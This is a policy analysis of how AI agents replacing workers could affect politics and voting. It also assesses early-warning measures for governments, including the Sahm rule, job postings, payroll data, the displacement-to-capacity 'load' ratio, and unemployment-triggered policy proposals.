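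Public budgets also adjust slowly. Autor and colleagues note that trade shocks raised the number of people claiming government support while reducing local tax revenue. Suppose a town collects $2,000 a year in tax from each of 10,000 workers, and supporting someone without a job costs it $6,000 a year. If 500 people lose their jobs at once and take a year to find new ones, the town is $4 million short, a fifth of its budget. If 100 people lose their jobs each year for five years, the town is $800,000 short each year. The total cost is the same, but in the first case the town may have to close schools or libraries, which also hurts people who kept their jobs. Competition for the remaining money may then turn one group of residents against another.

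A sudden closure may also make it easier for workers to agree on whom to blame. If a company closes a 300-person support desk in one month and names the AI agent that will replace it, the workers share a grievance and know where to direct it. If the company instead stops replacing people who leave, there is no event to protest. This gives companies a political reason, as well as a financial one, to shrink teams by attrition.

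But voters don't always blame job losses on the actual cause. Anelli and colleagues cite research in which people wanted protection from imports even when technology or weak demand had caused the job losses. They also describe an experiment in which participants choosing whom to lay off picked more immigrants when the company was automating than when it was restructuring for no stated reason. Job losses from AI could therefore help parties that campaign against immigration, even if those parties don't mention AI.

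A job also gives people a place in society, which money does not fully replace. *What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in the United Kingdom, the United States, Denmark and India. Only 26 percent of workers valued their job mainly for pay and benefits. A third valued the work itself, 23 percent the company of others, and 17 percent the status it gave them. One in five workers would not give up their job even for a guaranteed income 20 percent above their salary. Income support after a fast wave of layoffs could therefore prevent poverty and still leave many people angry.

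### Fear that runs ahead of job loss

People can react politically to the fear of losing their jobs. When a call centre dismisses 50 of its 500 staff, the other 450 wonder when they will lose theirs. The Institute for the Future of Work summarises research suggesting that this larger group matters more politically. Radical-right parties win over people who fear becoming worse off, such as routine workers and those who are just about managing, while people already in hardship become more apathetic about politics. The institute cautions that it is hard to measure how individuals perceive their own risk.

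In Jacobs's survey, workers who expected AI to harm jobs and job quality in their industry were more pessimistic about politics and more likely to see the political system as rigged. The link was strongest among people who valued work for its purpose, company or status. People who worked mainly for the money were the most negative about AI's political effects to begin with, but their views varied less with their expectations about jobs. These are associations, so gloomy people may simply expect the worst from both AI and politicians. Jacobs is affiliated with the University of Oxford and Google DeepMind, which supported the survey.

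Fear is also a poor guide to how many jobs are disappearing. *Digital divide, skills and perceptions on digitalisation in the European Union*, an analysis of a survey from before companies had AI agents to deploy, found that between 73.6 and 78.7 percent of people in every age group thought that robots steal people's jobs. If a poll today finds that three quarters of the public are worried, that may therefore be nothing new. A question about people's own jobs leaves more room to detect an increase, since only 45 to 50 percent thought a robot could do theirs.

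In October 2025 Bernie Sanders, a left-wing US senator, released a report warning that AI and automation could eliminate nearly 100 million American jobs in a decade. That is about 10 million a year, whereas employers in 2026 have announced AI-related cuts at a rate of about 155,000 a year. The two figures don't contradict each other, because the forecast is about the future and announcements leave out most jobs that employers decide not to fill. But voters who believe the forecast may react to a loss about 65 times as large as the announced one.

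A forecast can also change policy before any jobs are lost. A few months after the report, Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to stop construction of new AI data centres. If fear slows AI adoption in this way, it reduces the job losses people feared.

### Evidence against a simple effect of speed

Slow decline can radicalise voters too. Robots spread through Europe over more than two decades and still shifted votes to the radical right. Autor and colleagues cite research showing that, during the Great Depression, far-right movements did better in European countries where the slump lasted longer. They also cite a study finding that voting in legislatures becomes more polarised after financial crises, but only for a time. Both findings suggest that how long people stay worse off may matter more than how quickly their losses begin.

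A fast transition could do less political damage than a slow one if people recover from it. If 10 percent of a town's workers lose their jobs in one year and nearly all find similar work within two, the next election may come after the worst is over. If instead 1 percent lose their jobs each year for ten years and young people move away, the town holds several elections while it is visibly declining. Levy Yeyati's fast path is dangerous because jobs disappear quickly and a quarter of displaced workers never return to work.

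The evidence on whether generous benefits soften the reaction is discouraging. Jacobs reviews research in which welfare payments failed to stop workers who had lost out to technology from moving towards populist parties. These comparisons may understate the effect of benefits, since governments tend to spend the most where the losses are worst. Still, English labourers rioted in 1830 despite a system of poor relief, although that system was under growing strain. Anelli and colleagues add that promises of redistribution have lost credibility, partly because governments have had less money to spend since the financial crisis. The clearest protection in these studies was the availability of another job.

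Many people who lose their jobs withdraw from politics instead of rebelling. This is compatible with the higher turnout in districts exposed to Chinese imports. Suppose 5,000 of a district's 100,000 registered voters lose their jobs. If turnout among them falls by 10 points, the district loses 500 votes. For overall turnout to rise by 2.6 points, turnout among the other 95,000 would have to rise by 3.3 points. The political reaction would then come almost entirely from people who still have work, such as neighbours, relatives and shopkeepers.

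When political participation falls, a government hears less from the people it is failing. This may look like stability because nobody is rioting, but the government may not learn that its retraining programme doesn't work until those people's neighbours vote it out.

### What politicians say about AI and work

Job losses affect elections partly through how parties interpret them. Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, analysed about 1.5 million speeches in 33 national parliaments from January 2023 to April 2026. Their search for terms related to AI and automation in many languages returned 19,411 speeches. A language model then sorted these by whether they concerned work, whether they presented AI as a threat or an opportunity, and what action they proposed. The model's labels for whether a speech concerned work matched a human reader's in 97.8 percent of 538 cases.

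Speeches about AI and work are still rare, but their share is growing quickly. They number 5,317, or about 0.35 percent of the total. From 2023 to early 2026, speeches about AI rose from 1.06 to 1.70 percent of all speeches, and the share of them that concerned work rose from 18.0 to 33.8 percent. Multiplying these shares shows that speeches about AI and work tripled from 0.19 to 0.57 percent of all speeches.

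Of the responses that politicians proposed, 55.2 percent supported adoption and investment, 21.8 percent were rules or limits on AI, and 20.6 percent were training. Only 2.3 percent offered compensation, a broad category that included unemployment insurance, shorter working hours and basic income. Parliaments may discuss compensation more once more people have lost their jobs. But on the fast path, displacement peaks after about two years, and few countries could design and pass a new benefit in that time.

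The parties divided mainly over what AI means for workers. Among speeches with a clear view, about nine in ten from the radical left presented AI as a threat, while 80 to 86 percent of those from liberal, conservative, Christian-democratic and radical-right parties presented it as an opportunity. Social democrats presented it as a threat and as an opportunity about equally often. Parties in government were more positive than parties in opposition, even within the same political family.

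Radical-right parties gained votes where robots spread, but so far they are not campaigning against AI in parliament. They may not need to, because Anelli and colleagues suggest that workers who lost out to robots chose these parties for a general promise of protection, national control and a return to an earlier way of life. The parties can make that promise without taking a position on technology. But if layoffs increase, the left could use the radical right's enthusiastic speeches about AI against it.

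Speeches in the US Congress leaned strongly towards opportunity, in contrast to Sanders's warnings. The speeches studied run only to April 2026, so they don't cover the campaign for the November congressional elections. Parliamentary debate also reflects what politicians choose to discuss, not how voters feel. Chueri and Törnberg think that the people who lose out to AI may not yet be numerous enough to organise around.

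### If young graduates are affected first

In the payroll data, the jobs that seem to be missing are mostly those of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations, many of whom have degrees. Employers hired fewer people rather than dismissing workers, but this can still affect politics. Anelli and colleagues counted people as exposed if others like them used to get jobs that robots have since taken over, even if they never had such a job themselves. People who were exposed in this sense were more likely to vote for the radical right.

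Graduates may vote differently, however. Educated people tend to hold more liberal views on immigration and tradition, which makes the radical right less attractive to them. They might turn instead to the radical left, whose parties most often present AI as a threat to workers. If most of the affected graduates live in cities that one party wins easily, many votes could shift without any seat changing hands, as happened with Democratic gains in safe districts during the China shock.

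A graduate who expected to become an analyst but works in a shop could still be very frustrated, because the job provides an income but not the status that the degree seemed to promise. This frustration is closer to the fear of social decline, which the Institute for the Future of Work associates with radical votes, than to hardship, which it associates with apathy.

It is less clear whether graduates fear AI more than other workers do. *Automation, workers’ skills and job satisfaction* gives arguments for both sides. Less skilled workers do more routine tasks, so they have more to fear from machines. Highly educated workers read more about automation, which could make them more afraid, but they may also understand better how new technology could help them. In the older European survey, 45.2 percent of graduates thought a robot could do their job, slightly less than the 48 to 50 percent of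 people with less education.

So far, too few people are affected to decide many elections directly. The payroll gap corresponds to at most 0.9 percent of all jobs. If one in ten of the people affected switched from one main party to the other, the winning margin would change by less than 0.2 percentage points. The change would be larger if parents who paid for their degrees and students who expect the same treatment also switched.

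Hiring fell within a year or two in some occupations and more slowly in others. Researchers could test the effect of speed directly with a survey that follows graduates who trained for each kind of occupation and asks them every year about their work, fears and votes. If hiring eventually fell by a similar amount in both, any lasting difference between the groups would be some of the first evidence about the effect of speed.

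## Which measures could warn governments early

In Levy Yeyati's model, doubling training capacity before displacement begins helps far more than expanding it while displacement is under way. A useful warning to governments therefore has to come while agents still do only a small part of the work.

### What a warning measure has to do

A measure can move months before job losses and still be no help, because its figures come out too late or the government needs too long to react. What remains is

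usable lead = lead over job losses − publication delay − time needed to act

Governments can need months to act on a warning. Anthropic (2026) points out in a policy framework for the US labour market that many states still run unemployment insurance on old computer systems, which took months to deliver emergency extensions in the pandemic. Suppose job postings start to fall six months before layoffs. If the figures come out after two months and the state needs another five to change its benefits, help arrives a month after the layoffs.

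Officials also have to trust the measure. They will ignore it after a few false alarms, and they should not rely on it if companies can change the figure by relabelling what they do. It should cover small firms and contractors as well as large employers. It should also distinguish between business functions, because a training agency has to know whether to expect support staff or bookkeepers.

### The Sahm rule

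Governments already have a simple measure of this kind for recessions. The economist Claudia Sahm created it in 2019. Let ū be the average US unemployment rate over the latest three months. The rule gives a signal when

ū − (lowest ū in the previous 12 months) ≥ 0.5 percentage points

The averaging smooths out monthly noise, and the comparison with a recent low avoids arguments about what a normal unemployment rate is.

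According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Sahm Rule Trigger* (2024), the Sahm rule gave a signal by the fourth month of all nine recessions since 1960. It detects recessions rather than predicting them, but it is still quick compared with the National Bureau of Economic Research, which dates US recessions and sometimes announces one only after it has ended. The rule gave false alarms in November 1976 and in July 2024, when its value reached 0.53 and the economy went on growing. The sample is also small. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, detecting nine out of nine recessions is compatible with a rule that catches only 72 percent of recessions.

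Sahm's *Direct Stimulus Payments to Individuals* proposed using the signal to start relief without waiting for Congress. Everyone would receive a lump sum, adding up to 0.7 percent of GDP. Further payments would follow only if unemployment had risen by at least 2 percentage points in total.

The rule would work less well for AI because it measures a change over about a year, so it misses a slow rise. If unemployment went up by 0.04 points a month, it would go from 4 to 6.4 percent in five years, but the increase over any 12 months would be 0.48 points and the rule would never give a signal.

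The rule would also give a late warning if firms shrink by attrition before laying anyone off. With 30 percent of staff leaving each year, layoffs begin only when adoption reaches 30 percent on Levy Yeyati's fast path, and never begin on the slow one. If the people firms don't hire find other work, the rule would give a signal on the fast path about seven months after the first layoffs, when adoption had already passed 40 percent, and no signal on the slow path.

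If the people firms don't hire stay unemployed, the Sahm rule would react sooner, but officials might misread the signal. In 2024, about a third of the rise in unemployment came from people entering or re-entering the labour force, which was one reason to doubt that a recession had begun. Graduates who can't find a first job because agents do the work would be counted in the same group.

### How the available measures compare

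The table rates the main kinds of evidence on the six tests. The ratings are rough judgments.

| Measure | Lead over job losses | False alarms | Publication delay | Hard to manipulate? | Coverage | Separates functions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | Perhaps a year or more | Many | Days | Partly | Test tasks | No |
| AI companies' usage records | Months | Many | Weeks to months | No | One vendor's customers | Partly, through API workflows |
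| Business surveys on AI use | Months | Some | Weeks | Mostly | Nearly all industries, but few firms reply | Partly |
| Online job postings | Months | Many | Days | Partly | Advertised jobs | Possible from the full text |
| Payroll records | Months, if hiring falls first | Some | One to two months | Yes | One provider's clients | No, only occupations |
| Layoff announcements | Little | Many | Days to weeks | No | Mostly large employers | Rarely |
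| Legal layoff notices | About 60 days | Few | Days to weeks | Mostly | Large layoffs | Sometimes |
| Unemployment rate | None | Some | Weeks | Yes | Whole country | No |
| Firms' own staff and case records | Months | Few | Mostly unpublished | Only with audits | One firm | Yes |

The measures that move first give the most false alarms, and the only one that distinguishes well between business functions is not public. Combining measures helps if their false alarms have different causes. Suppose usage records give a false alarm in one year out of two and job postings in one out of four. If the errors are independent, both will give a false alarm in one year out of eight. Postings and payrolls are a worse pair, because higher interest rates can depress both.

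### Software development from September 2025

Agents have advanced furthest in software development, and several measures cover the same months. The sequence starts on 29 September 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Code 2.0. The table gives the time between each later sign and May 2026, when announced layoffs that employers attributed to AI peaked.

| Sign | When it appeared | Months before the layoff peak | When the public could see it |
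|---|---|---|---|
| Release of Claude Code 2.0 | 29 September 2025 | 8 | Same day |
| Agentic share of OpenRouter's tokens reaches 21.5%, up from 8.5% in September | December 2025 | 5 | November 2026 |
| Postings at companies with high agentic betas show their largest shortfall | January 2026 | 4 | November 2026 |
| Anthropic's technical managers start to discuss needing fewer juniors | January 2026 | 4 | October 2026 |
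| Young workers' payroll employment in exposed occupations | Falling since 2023, with no visible break after the release | None | Monthly since June 2026 |
| AI-attributed layoffs peak | May 2026 | 0 | Early June 2026 |

As theory predicts, a better agent came first, followed by more use, fewer job advertisements and then more layoffs. But the results were published in nearly the opposite order. Usage and postings led layoffs by four or five months, but Borri and colleagues published those results six months after the layoff peak, too late to give a warning. Most of that delay came from the time the research took. OpenRouter records its tokens as customers use them and Lightcast records the day each advertisement appears, so a statistical office that bought both datasets could probably have published December's figures in January.

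Only the product release came before the peak, but it is a poor signal by itself because AI companies often release new versions.

Some of these measures cover more than software. The layoff count covers all industries, and the postings cover every kind of job at listed companies. In January, the shortfall in postings was 7.6 percent for a company whose agentic beta was one standard deviation higher. The payroll data identify software developers, and the Stanford Digital Economy Lab reports large declines among those aged 22 to 25, modest declines in the next age groups and growth among the rest. But those comparisons start in November 2022, almost three years before the agent that was supposed to come first.

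The layoff count is also a poor yardstick because a few large employers' schedules can shift it, so moving five months before layoffs peaked is weak evidence that a measure gives early warning.

An alarm based on the same usage series would have given a false warning earlier. If a government had set it to go off in any month when the agentic share rose by more than five percentage points, it would first have gone off in May 2025, when the share jumped from 7.2 to 15.4 percent. The share fell back to 8.5 percent in June, and Borri and colleagues found no significant link between agentic betas and postings in any month before the September release. The alarm would next have gone off in December, and that warning would have looked correct.

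One success is very little evidence. It is compatible with a measure that works only 5 percent of the time, by the calculation used above for the Sahm rule. Researchers would need similar sequences in customer support, accounting and recruitment, with the alarm level fixed in advance.

### Displacement compared with capacity

Even a reliable forecast of displacement would not show how much harm to expect, because that depends on how many people can move into new work. The most useful quantity is the ratio of the two, which Levy Yeyati calls the load:

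load = displacement flow ÷ adjustment capacity

If 1.3 percent of the workforce loses its jobs to automation each year and 2.6 percent can complete a move into new work, the load is 1.3 divided by 2.6, or 0.5. Unlike an exposure index, the load has a natural danger level of 1, above which people lose jobs faster than they can move into new ones, however well the system works.

Crowding begins well before that. At the peak of the slow path, 27 percent of a newcomer's chance of finding work comes at other people's expense if the load is 0.5, 60 percent if it is 1 and 96 percent if it is 2.

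The faster adoption is, the less time a government has between a warning and the danger level. In Levy Yeyati's main scenario, capacity is 2.625 percent of the workforce a year. The load takes almost six years to rise from 0.5 to 1 on the slow path, but only about nine months on the fast path, where it reaches 1 when adoption is at just 8 percent of its final level. An alarm at 0.5 would give a government enough time on the slow path but barely enough on the fast one.

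The payroll data imply a current load of at most about 0.1, because the shortfall is no more than 0.25 percent of the workforce a year and most of it is hiring that never happened. If that were the start of the fast path, the load would reach 0.5 in about 21 months.

All of this depends on the assumed capacity, which is hard to estimate in good times. The model calculates capacity from the number of people in the queue and the number who finish each year. If 2 percent of the workforce is in the queue and 1.9 percent finishes per year, the formula gives a capacity of 4.2 percent. If the true number finishing is 1.7 percent, capacity is 3.0 percent, and if it is 2.1 percent, capacity is 6.7 percent. An error of about a tenth in either direction in the number finishing therefore makes the capacity estimate uncertain by more than a factor of two, because a short queue puts little strain on the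 system. A government could measure capacity better in regions that have already had a large closure.

To compute the load, a statistical office would need a monthly count of people who lost a job because of automation, and a record of how many of them are still looking, have found lasting work or have given up. It should also count new entrants who would have gone into the affected work, since they compete for the same training places and vacancies. Regional loads matter too, because a laid-off support worker in one state can't easily use a training place in another.

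### The missing series

Counting the people who lose work to agents has to start with data from inside companies, and four series would supply most of it. The most important is the number of staff and the volume of output in each function, such as employees and cases handled on a support desk. Statistical offices could use the UN's classification of functions so that all companies report "customer support" in the same way. The other three series are the volume of work done by outside suppliers, the number of cases that agents close without a person, and agent hours. Agent hours are the least informative, but they may rise before staffing changes.

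A fairly small survey could be useful. Suppose the yearly change in agents' share of support work has a standard deviation of 30 percentage points across firms. If 2,000 randomly chosen firms report, the average change has a margin of error of about 1.3 points, which is small enough to detect a gain of 5 points a year. The same firms would have to report each time, and small firms would need a simpler form.

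Current US proposals rely mostly on surveys and voluntary reporting. The AI DATA Act would have the Census Bureau add questions about AI adoption and its effects on workers to its biweekly business survey every quarter for ten years, according to Senator Kelly's office (2026). The Departments of Labor and Commerce would publish a yearly report combining the answers with other federal data. The *AI Workforce PREPARE Act* (U.S. Congress) would use existing surveys, voluntary industry reports and more detailed layoff notices, and would produce job forecasts with ranges that reflect uncertainty about AI's progress. *S. 4476* (U.S. Congress, 2026) relies on AI developers and users to disclose workforce data voluntarily. Firms with good news are the most likely to volunteer, so the data could understate job displacement.

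### Who is building a warning system

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab runs the most developed system. Its payroll dashboard, built with ADP, has appeared monthly since June 2026 and covers about 25,000 employers and more than 730 occupations. Richardson, in *Taking the guesswork out of AI prognostications*, says it can detect changes in particular occupations before they affect national totals.

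The Stanford Digital Economy Lab also tracks 12 signs that AI is transforming the whole US economy, and collects surveys of adoption. In May 2026, it found no evidence of a transformation in seven of the signs, mild evidence in three and strong evidence in two. One of those two is the share of income that goes to owners of capital. That share has been rising for a long time, so an alarm based on it could go off even if AI had no effect.

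The Budget Lab at Yale tracks the labour market with the monthly Current Population Survey. According to the Stanford lab's summary, Yale has found little relationship between exposure to AI and overall employment, including in a follow-up that allowed for other differences between occupations. Both trackers can be right, since Yale's result covers workers of all ages and Stanford's decline is mostly among the young. A government that relied on Stanford's measure alone would have responded in late 2023 to a decline that AI probably did not cause, while one that waited for Yale's to show a decline would not respond until young workers' losses had spread to everyone else.

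The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI Workforce Research Hub in the Department of Labor. GovAI's *Understanding AI's Labor Market Impacts* sets out how the hub could collect data and produce frequent analyses. Congress has also encouraged the Bureau of Labor Statistics to study job loss, creation and displacement due to AI, in a statement accompanying its 2026 budget. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Improving Federal Survey Data Collection on AI's Workforce Impacts* (2026) reports that nine senators from both parties wrote to the statistical agencies this spring to press for better data. SCSP (2026), a US technology policy group, concluded that the data for real-time tracking do not yet exist at the necessary scale or quality.

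The UK government launched its AI and Future of Work Unit in January 2026 to monitor AI's effects and advise on when new policies are needed, according to Markson (2026), in *New cross-government AI and Future of Work Unit launched*. Its supporting panel includes the head of a trade union. In its own review of the evidence that month, the government acknowledged that it could not yet answer many of the most important policy questions. Anthropic wants a similar small unit in the United States that would also test whether institutions could absorb a shock.

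The European Commission's October 2026 briefing is the clearest recent source for the European Union. It gives a level of adoption, but a warning system would need that figure measured repeatedly for each business function.

### Policies that start at a threshold

Some US proposals would tie a measure directly to a response, as Sahm did, so that help does not have to wait for a vote. Axios' *Schatz plots AI jobs bills* (2026) describes one such plan by Democratic senator Brian Schatz. The think tank Third Way proposes another in its *AI Disruption Plan*.

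| Proposal | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|
| AI Tax and Work Protection Act | Unemployment above 5% | Higher tax on AI companies, which pays for public jobs |
| Schatz's plan | Unemployment above 5.5% for two quarters | Agencies put jobs first in grants, loans and regulation |
| Anthropic's framework | Unemployment of about 10% | Longer unemployment benefits, retraining, limits on the pace of displacement |
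| Third Way's plan | A spike in layoffs | More generous unemployment insurance |

Three House Democrats introduced the AI Tax and Work Protection Act in August. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* that large AI companies would pay 2 percent of the value of their tokens or 3 percent of their AI revenue, whichever is more, while unemployment is 5 percent or less. Both rates would rise with unemployment. The token tax would be larger only if the tokens were worth more than 1.5 times the revenue, which might happen at a company that gives much of its AI away.

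The bill's trigger can raise the tax on AI when unemployment rises for reasons unrelated to AI. An oil shock that pushed unemployment to 7 percent would raise the tax even if agents had replaced no workers. One supporter quoted in *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), from Rep. Casar's office, argues that the tax will raise little money if AI does not replace workers. That is doubtful, because AI companies can sell a great deal to firms that keep all their staff.

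In *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*, Leddy reports that Elena Patel and Tracy Gordon of the Brookings Institution object to AI taxes more generally, because such a tax would slow adoption without necessarily raising much revenue. They would rather change how the tax system treats capital as a whole. Slower adoption is a drawback if displacement is low, but it could be a benefit if the load is near 1.

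The best argument for using the unemployment rate is that companies can't easily manipulate it. Measures that depend on employers' accounts of their own motives are much weaker. For example, under the bill, a company that runs an open-weight model, which anyone can download, pays the tax only if it uses the model to reduce workforce costs. New York's layoff form has the same weakness, and by early 2026 no employer had cited automation on it as a reason for layoffs.

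But unemployment is a slow trigger. Schatz's plan would wait for two quarters of unemployment above 5.5 percent. On the fast path, about 4.4 percent of the workforce would lose their jobs in six months near the peak. The plan would catch the slow rise that the Sahm rule misses, though if unemployment started at 4 percent and rose by 0.04 points a month, it would take more than three years to pass 5.5 percent. The unemployment rate also leaves out people who give up looking for work, as many displaced workers do on the fast path. Anthropic therefore suggests also watching participation, underemployment, wages and labour's share of income.

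Since 1970, the federal Extended Benefits programme has lengthened unemployment insurance when a state's unemployment is high. Anthropic notes that the programme's triggers can fire late and unevenly, and that Congress has repeatedly had to pass emergency extensions as well. Anthropic favours an automatic extension that is the same in every state.

Anthropic and Third Way also propose wage insurance, which pays part of the difference when a displaced worker takes a lower-paid job. US evidence suggests that it raises employment and can pay for itself through lower benefit costs and higher tax revenue, but studies in Canada and Germany are less encouraging. In Anthropic's framework, wage insurance would start when unemployment is at an ordinary level of about 5 percent, so a late signal would matter less. Anthropic sells agents, and its proposals leave firms free to automate until unemployment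 is severe.

The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* argues for relying on unemployment insurance, which exists in every state and can respond to many kinds of shock. Its main advantage here is that nobody has to prove AI caused a layoff. The New York Post's *Dem Policymakers Plan to Exploit AI Job Fears* (2026) adds that new programmes could suffer the same kind of fraud as pandemic aid. But Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* points out that the system was designed for temporary job loss, not for a lasting change in which jobs exist. Unemployment insurance also does little for graduates who have never had a job.

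A government can set a different trigger for each response. A response that costs C and would save B if displacement arrives is worth funding when the probability of displacement is above C/B. For example, extra training places that cost $2 billion and would save $20 billion are worth funding at any probability above 10 percent, while payments that cost 0.7 percent of GDP and would save 1 percent need a probability above 70 percent. A noisy early measure, such as job postings combined with usage records, would therefore justify the training places but not the payments if its warnings were right one time in five.
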